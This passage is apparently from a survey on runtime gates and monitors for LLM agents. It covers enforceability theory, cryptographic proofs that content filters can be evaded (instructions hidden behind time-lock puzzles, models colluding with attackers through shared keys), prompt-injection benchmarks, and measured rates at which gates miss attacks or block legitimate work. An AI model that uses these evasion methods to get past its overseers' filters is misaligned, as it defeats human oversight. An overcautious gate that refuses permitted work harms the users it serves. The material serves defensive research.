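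Some safety properties are also unenforceable. Suppose the rule is that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. A run breaks this rule at a definite moment, but Schneider points out that a monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit were ten program steps instead, the monitor could halt the program before the eleventh step.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) treats clock ticks as events that a monitor sees but can't prevent. The monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login, but it can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because it can't stop the clock if no delivery has come. The paper's condition for enforceability is essentially controllability, the requirement that no uncontrollable event leads out of the allowed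 behaviour.

A monitor could still prevent late deliveries by refusing all requests. Basin and colleagues don't count this as enforcement, because it also blocks requests that would have led to an on-time delivery. In supervisory control theory, such losses are acceptable if unavoidable, and the goal is to find the policy that minimizes them.

The requirement that the agent can always finish isn't a safety property, because it depends on what can still happen as well as on what has happened. Schneider's result that monitors can enforce only safety properties applies to monitors that use nothing beyond the steps they have observed. Supervisory control avoids this limit by using the model to delete states before the run starts. At run time the gate only has to keep the agent in the remaining states, and staying in them is an ordinary safety property.

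### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out, then release them all once they form an allowed sequence.

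This is enough to enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, if the monitor can decide which finite sequences are allowed and the empty sequence is one of them. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its initial parts do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the rule that a program may do anything as long as it eventually performs an audit. The monitor enforces the audit rule by holding back every action until the program requests the audit.

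The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property if the program uses several files. The program might always open the next file before closing the previous one, so that every file is eventually closed but some file is always open. A monitor that waited until all the files were closed would hold the program's actions back forever.

Delaying an action works only if the program can continue without its real effect. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. Some actions also have a different effect if they happen later.

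Ray applies this distinction to gates that must decide on each tool call before it runs. Suppose the agent must eventually confirm every payment. A monitor that can delay payments holds each one until the agent confirms it. A gate that can't delay payments must either admit one that the agent may never confirm or refuse one that it would have confirmed. Ray proves that such gates can enforce only safety properties, even if they can replace one call with another.

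System designers can sometimes make it possible to delay an action. The staging area in the two-phase rollout does this. An email tool that saves drafts would also let an agent finish writing before the gate decides what to send.

### Can a filter judge the content?

Since the gate doesn't judge content, an operator might add a filter that does. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters can fail, under assumptions from cryptography. Its main theorem covers filters that check prompts before a language model receives them. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many processors in parallel.

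The theorem states that, for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent source. Roughly, the attacker hides an instruction behind a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

A filter that rejects every prompt is perfectly safe, so Ball and colleagues also require permissiveness, meaning that the filter must accept innocent prompts with high probability. In the theorem's setting, any efficient filter that meets this requirement must accept harmful prompts almost as often as innocent ones.

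More powerful filters can also fail if the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, no filter that runs in polynomial time can tell the prompts apart, assuming one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). If the model instead has a public key that the filter also knows, the same holds assuming public-key encryption exists. Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

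Ball and colleagues prove that any model has a counterpart that runs about as fast and produces harmful outputs that no efficient output filter can distinguish from the original's. This result again assumes time-lock puzzles, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The construction changes the standard of harm as well as the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how innocent prompts that gave benign results under the original standard count as harmful under the new one, as do their results.

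These theorems show that some models defeat every efficient filter, but they don't show that the models in use do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main construction may behave in a contrived way. They also note that an output filter is trivial to build wherever harm is easy to recognise. The theorems don't cover overseers that can inspect the model's internals.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe. That conclusion is too broad if it covers gates on tool calls. The release agent's gate, for example, can check for an approval without understanding the prompt.

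The theorems are more relevant to the filter that checks the arguments of admitted calls. A hijacked agent might similarly disguise a secret as an ordinary message, and the filter might not notice. Closing the network after a read, as in the secrets example, works however the agent encodes the secret, but it also blocks harmless connections.

### Narrow workflows and general tools

Many of these difficulties shrink when an agent does a narrow job with a few well-defined tools. The gate can then look up the facts it needs, such as whether an order has already shipped. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small Python checks on the arguments of tool calls and the contents of a database. The checks improved safety and task success, because the calls they blocked would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible.

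Simple rules are also easier to check for mistakes. Ray shows that if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can determine for every set of rules whether it forbids anything. An algorithm can do this for a more restricted language, which can still express spending caps for each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

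The reply is much weaker for an agent with a general-purpose shell. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must not upload a copy of a confidential file unless it has since rewritten the copy. If the agent writes and copies files through separate tools, a rule can track each copy. If it uses a shell, each event is a string of commands, and the rule can only approximate what the designer wants. Schneider similarly warned that "no Send after FileRead" works only if the designer has identified every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

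### More detail allows more, but needs a larger model

A model merges many real situations into one state, and the gate has to treat them all alike, so the most permissive policy for a coarse model may be much stricter than the best policy for a more detailed one. The gate also has to treat histories that leave the same log alike, but in a model the information is missing because the designer chose to leave it out.

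Suppose an agent works for ten clients. It may read their files and email them, but once it has read one client's files, it must not email any other client. Consider how much a gate could record:

| What the gate records | States | Emails it can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| whether the agent has read any client's files | 2 | to anyone before the first read, then none |
| exactly which clients' files it has read | 1,024 | all that the rule allows |
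| no client, one named client, or several | 12 | all that the rule allows |

Under the two-state model, the agent can't read a client's file and then email that client, which may be its whole job. The 1,024-state model allows this, but most of its detail is unnecessary. Once the agent has read two clients' files, the rule forbids all further emails, so it no longer matters which two clients they were. The 12-state model keeps only the distinctions that affect later decisions.

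Finding such a compact model isn't always possible. When Gu and Zhu tie each approval to a particular file, the gate can handle several releases at once without confusing their approvals. But the expanded net can be exponentially larger than the compact description, and the number of states can be exponentially larger than the expanded net.

Gates can also record facts about the data the agent handles. According to *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), some recent monitors can't express rules about the data that tools read or change. *ActGov* (2026) describes a gate that records where each argument of a call came from. The same address may be harmless if the user supplied it and malicious if it came from an untrusted email. A gate without this information would have to refuse the address in both cases or risk admitting it when it is malicious.

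A more detailed interface also creates more chances for error. In ActGov, a language model assigns some of the labels, such as the source of an argument, and fixed rules then decide whether to admit the call. Limiting the model to this task reduces errors, but if the model labels an attacker's address as the user's, the gate may admit the call even though its rules are correct.

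## How much useful work do gates on current AI agents block?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best gates stopped most of the harm they targeted, and agents completed about as many tasks with them as without. A cruder safeguard in one of these tests reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly three quarters. People or language models wrote the rules for each gate, so the tests measure how much useful work those particular rules block, and the rules may be stricter than safety requires.

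### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes ContrAgent, a gate from September 2026. It monitors tool calls and their results, the model's input and output text, and running totals such as the number of refunds so far. It can block a call before it runs, redirect it to a safer one, or pass it to a human. It can also withhold a result from the agent.

Its rules are *contracts*, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A language model drafts the contracts from policy documents in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". People then review the drafts. Each assumption and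 guarantee corresponds to a finite automaton that takes one step each time the agent acts.

ContrAgent refuses a call only if it would violate the contract permanently, meaning that no continuation of the run could still satisfy the contract. Suppose a contract forbids refunds before an approval and caps them at $42. Even after the approval, a $50 refund would break the contract whatever happens next, so ContrAgent refuses it. If the contract also requires a confirmation after a refund, a confirmation that hasn't been sent yet is not a permanent violation, because the agent can still send it.

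The developers tested ContrAgent on a running agent with SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it correctly leaves undone. These are the averages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per field:

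| Safeguard | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% | – |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model and ContrAgent were equally safe, but the second model blocked most of the permitted work. The difference between ContrAgent and the prompt grew with the length of the procedure. For procedures with ten or more constraints, the agent completed 18% of permitted tasks with the procedure in its prompt and all of them with ContrAgent. But on the shortest procedures, with one or two constraints, ContrAgent lowered the success rate from 93% to 78%.

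With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98%, but its success fell to 68%. With the prompt, safety dropped to 45% because the model often didn't follow the procedure.

The developers also ran the contracts over recorded SOPBench sessions from 23 models. For 19 of them, the contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe sessions, and the highest rate was 4.5%. But the contracts caught only about 75% of the unsafe sessions, and only 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The developers attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts. The 55% is hard to reconcile with the same model's 98% safety in the live test, though the live tasks may have been easier for the contracts to cover.

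The other three benchmarks used only recorded sessions. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. ContrAgent treated every value from a tool's output as untrusted, and blocked a call with side effects if its target was untrusted and outside the task's set of legitimate targets. Across 22 models, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The legitimate targets came from the benchmark's reference solutions and default environment, so the gate had information that an operator would have to supply in practice. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so no gate on tool calls could have stopped them. In some of these, for example, the attacker only wanted the agent to say something in its reply.

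R-Judge contains 571 recorded sessions, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe sessions, and 97% of its alarms were correct, which implies false alarms in about 8 of the 270 safe sessions.

On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome on all four attempts in 25–60% of tasks, depending on the field. When the agent also had to follow every rule, the share was 0% in every field. Nearly all the successful sessions broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the shares rose to 59% for retail, 26% for airlines and 19% for telecoms. A gate that enforced it would have interrupted almost every successful session over what looks like a formality.

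### AgentSpec, Progent, CaMeL and Agent-C

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger may be a proposed action or a change in the environment, and the condition can refer to the run so far. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

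One study tested handwritten rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With them, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

AgentSpec's test on a coding agent contained only risky instructions, so it can't show how much ordinary work the rules would block. However, the researchers inspected the 333 programs that the rules flagged and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. AgentSpec asked a person about flagged programs, but a gate that simply refused them would have blocked all 58.

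Rules can also be too strict because a language model wrote them. OpenAI's o1 model turned the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task. The policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use, and the gate blocks everything else. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a change to the policy. A solver checks whether the new policy allows any call the old one didn't. If it does, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect immediately.

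Suppose a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The instructions require reading other messages and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes these permissions and an approver grants them. One of the other messages might contain a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model tries to follow it and proposes that permission too, the approver can refuse.

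With Progent, 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. In the worst case Shi and colleagues tested, where the approver accepts everything, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 39.9% without Progent. With human review, no attacks succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

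CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, derives the agent's program from the user's request and prevents untrusted data from changing it. According to Shi and colleagues, this requires changes inside the agent and affects its usefulness. The email task suggests one reason for the effect on usefulness, because the agent learns what to do only from the email. A design that strictly prevented such text from determining the next step could not complete the task.

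Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks each tool call while the model is still writing it. Its rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and facts in the tools' databases. One rule requires the agent to identify a customer before it looks up an order, and to check that the order belongs to that customer. A solver checks whether the run so far, plus the proposed call, has any continuation that satisfies all the rules. If it finds none, the model has to write a different call.

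On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, no agent broke a rule under Agent-C, and most completed more tasks than they did without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of retail tasks, up from 76.5%, and the open model Qwen3-32B completed 53.3%, up from 25.5%. Part of this gain is because a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. Without Agent-C, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in 38% of retail tasks, so it could not have scored higher than that.

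Agent-C was also slow. Averaged over retail and airline tasks, Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds per task with it and 333 without.

### Automatic approval of coding agents' actions

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without a check. For other actions, a classifier replaces human approval. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. It first gives a quick verdict that leans towards blocking, then uses step-by-step reasoning to reconsider any action that verdict would block.

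| Share of actions | Quick verdict alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the gate far more permissive but also about triples its misses. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Even with a needless-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 tool calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one needless block if errors were independent. Anthropic says the agent usually needs one retry after such a block.

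Human approval is a weak alternative. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to this account, and 97% according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The experiment covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show whether human approval or auto mode blocks less harmless work.

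The announcement also reports a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, which tried 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a similar automatic reviewer. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks on Codex succeeded 19.0% of the time without the reviewer and 5.8% with it. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate for Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so there were very few successful attacks for the gate to prevent.

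besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a less favourable result second-hand, from an outside stress test with 128 scenarios such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked, and it blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, so a better classifier wouldn't have caught them.

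### Which results can be compared?

The table gives the main results for each gate. An arrow leads from the result without the gate to the result with it.

| Gate and test | Harm | Useful work | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent, SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | forbidden tasks handled wrongly: 68% → 2% | permitted tasks completed: 91% → 90% | 0.135 s per task |
| ContrAgent, AgentDojo recordings, GPT-4o | successful attacks: 47.7% → 11.1% | tasks completed: 72.6% → 71.8% | 0.16 ms per call |
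| AgentSpec, household robot | dangerous tasks carried out: up to 79% → 0% | safe tasks completed: 58.6% → 54.3% | 1–3 ms per check |
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | successful attacks: 39.9% → 1.0% | about the same | extra model calls to update the policy |
| Agent-C, τ-bench retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | attackers' goals achieved: 29.4% → 0% | tasks completed within the rules: 76.5% → 80.5% | – |
| Agent-C, τ-bench retail, Qwen3-32B | attackers' goals achieved: 13.7% → 0% | tasks completed within the rules: 25.5% → 53.3% | 147 s per task, averaged over retail and airline |
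| Claude Code auto mode, Anthropic's own data | overeager actions missed: 17% | harmless calls blocked: 0.4% | one or two classifier passes per checked action |

Most comparisons between rows are invalid. ContrAgent and Progent were both tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time without a gate in one test and 39.9% in the other, so the two tests did not use the same mix of attacks. The Progent test also used a live agent that could recover from a refusal, while the ContrAgent test replayed old sessions and counted a task as failed as soon as the gate blocked anything.

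The percentages for useful work also measure different things. Some of these tests, though not Agent-C's, give credit to an agent that finishes a task but breaks a rule on the way. Auto mode's 0.4% is a share of calls, and an agent may still finish its task after a call is blocked. Most of the tests used models that are now old, and newer models may make fewer calls that need blocking or recover better when one is blocked.

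Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Agent-C's developers ran AgentSpec on the same tasks with Qwen3-32B. On retail tasks, agents completed 37.4% within the rules under AgentSpec and 53.3% under Agent-C. On airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better, with 38.7% against 35.8%, although its agents broke a rule in about a fifth of the tasks. The comparison is still imperfect because Agent-C's developers wrote the rules that AgentSpec enforced.

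### Why do agents lose useful work?

An agent may fail a permitted task because a rule is too strict, because the gate lacks information, or because the agent reacts badly to a refusal. The ban on pouring is an example of a rule that is too strict. The remedy is to rewrite the rule, since even the most permissive policy has to enforce a bad rule.

Auto mode shows how the information a gate receives affects its decisions. Anthropic tried a classifier that saw only tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had explicitly asked for, because it couldn't see their requests. Showing the classifier the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs, in addition to the user's messages, made it worse at catching overeager actions. The overseers in supervisory control theory can ignore extra information, but a language model can't reliably ignore a persuasive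 explanation. After Anthropic gave the classifier facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for this version, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall.

Across the seven fields, ContrAgent lowered average success only in healthcare, from 90% to 83%, because the agent didn't try again after a refusal, though it was free to. ContrAgent also added 0.135 seconds per task. Its checks took about 0.1 milliseconds per call, so most of that time must have come from elsewhere, presumably from extra turns after refusals.

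Agent-C provides a cleaner test because it compares two ways for the model to recover from a refusal under the same rules. In the first, the model goes back to the start of the rejected call and writes a new one. In the second, it receives the whole prompt again. Qwen3-8B followed the rules every time with both methods, but it completed 42.1% of retail tasks with the first and 36.5% with the second. It also produced 40% fewer output tokens with the first.

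### Is any of these policies maximal?

Gu and Zhu reviewed CaMeL, Progent, AgentSpec and ProbGuard, the monitor with risk thresholds. They conclude that none of them derives a maximally permissive policy from a workflow model that includes uncontrollable events. ContrAgent and Agent-C don't either. Agent-C is proven to admit only calls that comply with the rules, but not to admit all such calls. It discards a call whenever its solver fails to find a compliant continuation within two minutes. Progent's solver can check whether one policy allows more calls than another, which is close to comparing their permissiveness, but Progent uses this only to decide which policy changes need approval.

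For simple rules, it would be easy to prove that a gate is the most permissive safe one. Suppose the agent may not look up an order before identifying the customer, the gate sees both steps, and the agent may stop at any time. Only the lookup can break this rule, and the gate can refuse it. A gate that refuses only lookups made before identification allows everything the rule allows, so no safe gate can be more permissive. Many of SOPBench's constraints appear to be of this kind. For those, a better gate policy could not have saved the lost work without a change to the rules or the agent.

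An overseer that blocks only at the moment of violation is unsafe if an event it can't control can complete the violation. ContrAgent and Agent-C allow a call if *some* continuation satisfies the rules, but a safe overseer has to check *every* sequence of uncontrollable events that could follow.

Both gates would let the one-phase release agent start a rollout, because the rollout could finish without an incident. Neither could then stop the release from going live during a freeze. ContrAgent could withhold the rollout's result from the agent, but the release would still be live. A contract could assume that no incident happens during a rollout. The agent would then not be at fault if one did, but the assumption wouldn't prevent it.

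The agent can also get stuck. Suppose one contract requires the agent to email every customer it has refunded, and another forbids it from emailing a customer after recording that they have opted out. Before deployment, ContrAgent checks whether some run satisfies all its contracts together. This check passes because a run in which nobody opts out satisfies both. If a customer later opts out and the agent proposes to refund them, ContrAgent checks each contract separately. It allows the refund because each contract can still be satisfied on its own. The agent then has to send an email that the gate must refuse.

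Agent-C would refuse this refund, because it looks for one continuation that satisfies all the rules at once. But its solver can choose the results of future calls. Suppose the agent may email a refunded customer only after the customer has passed an identity check, and a failed check is final. The solver can choose a passing result, so Agent-C allows the refund. If the customer then fails, the agent can never send the required email. A supervisor computed from a model with both outcomes would block the refund until the customer had passed the check.
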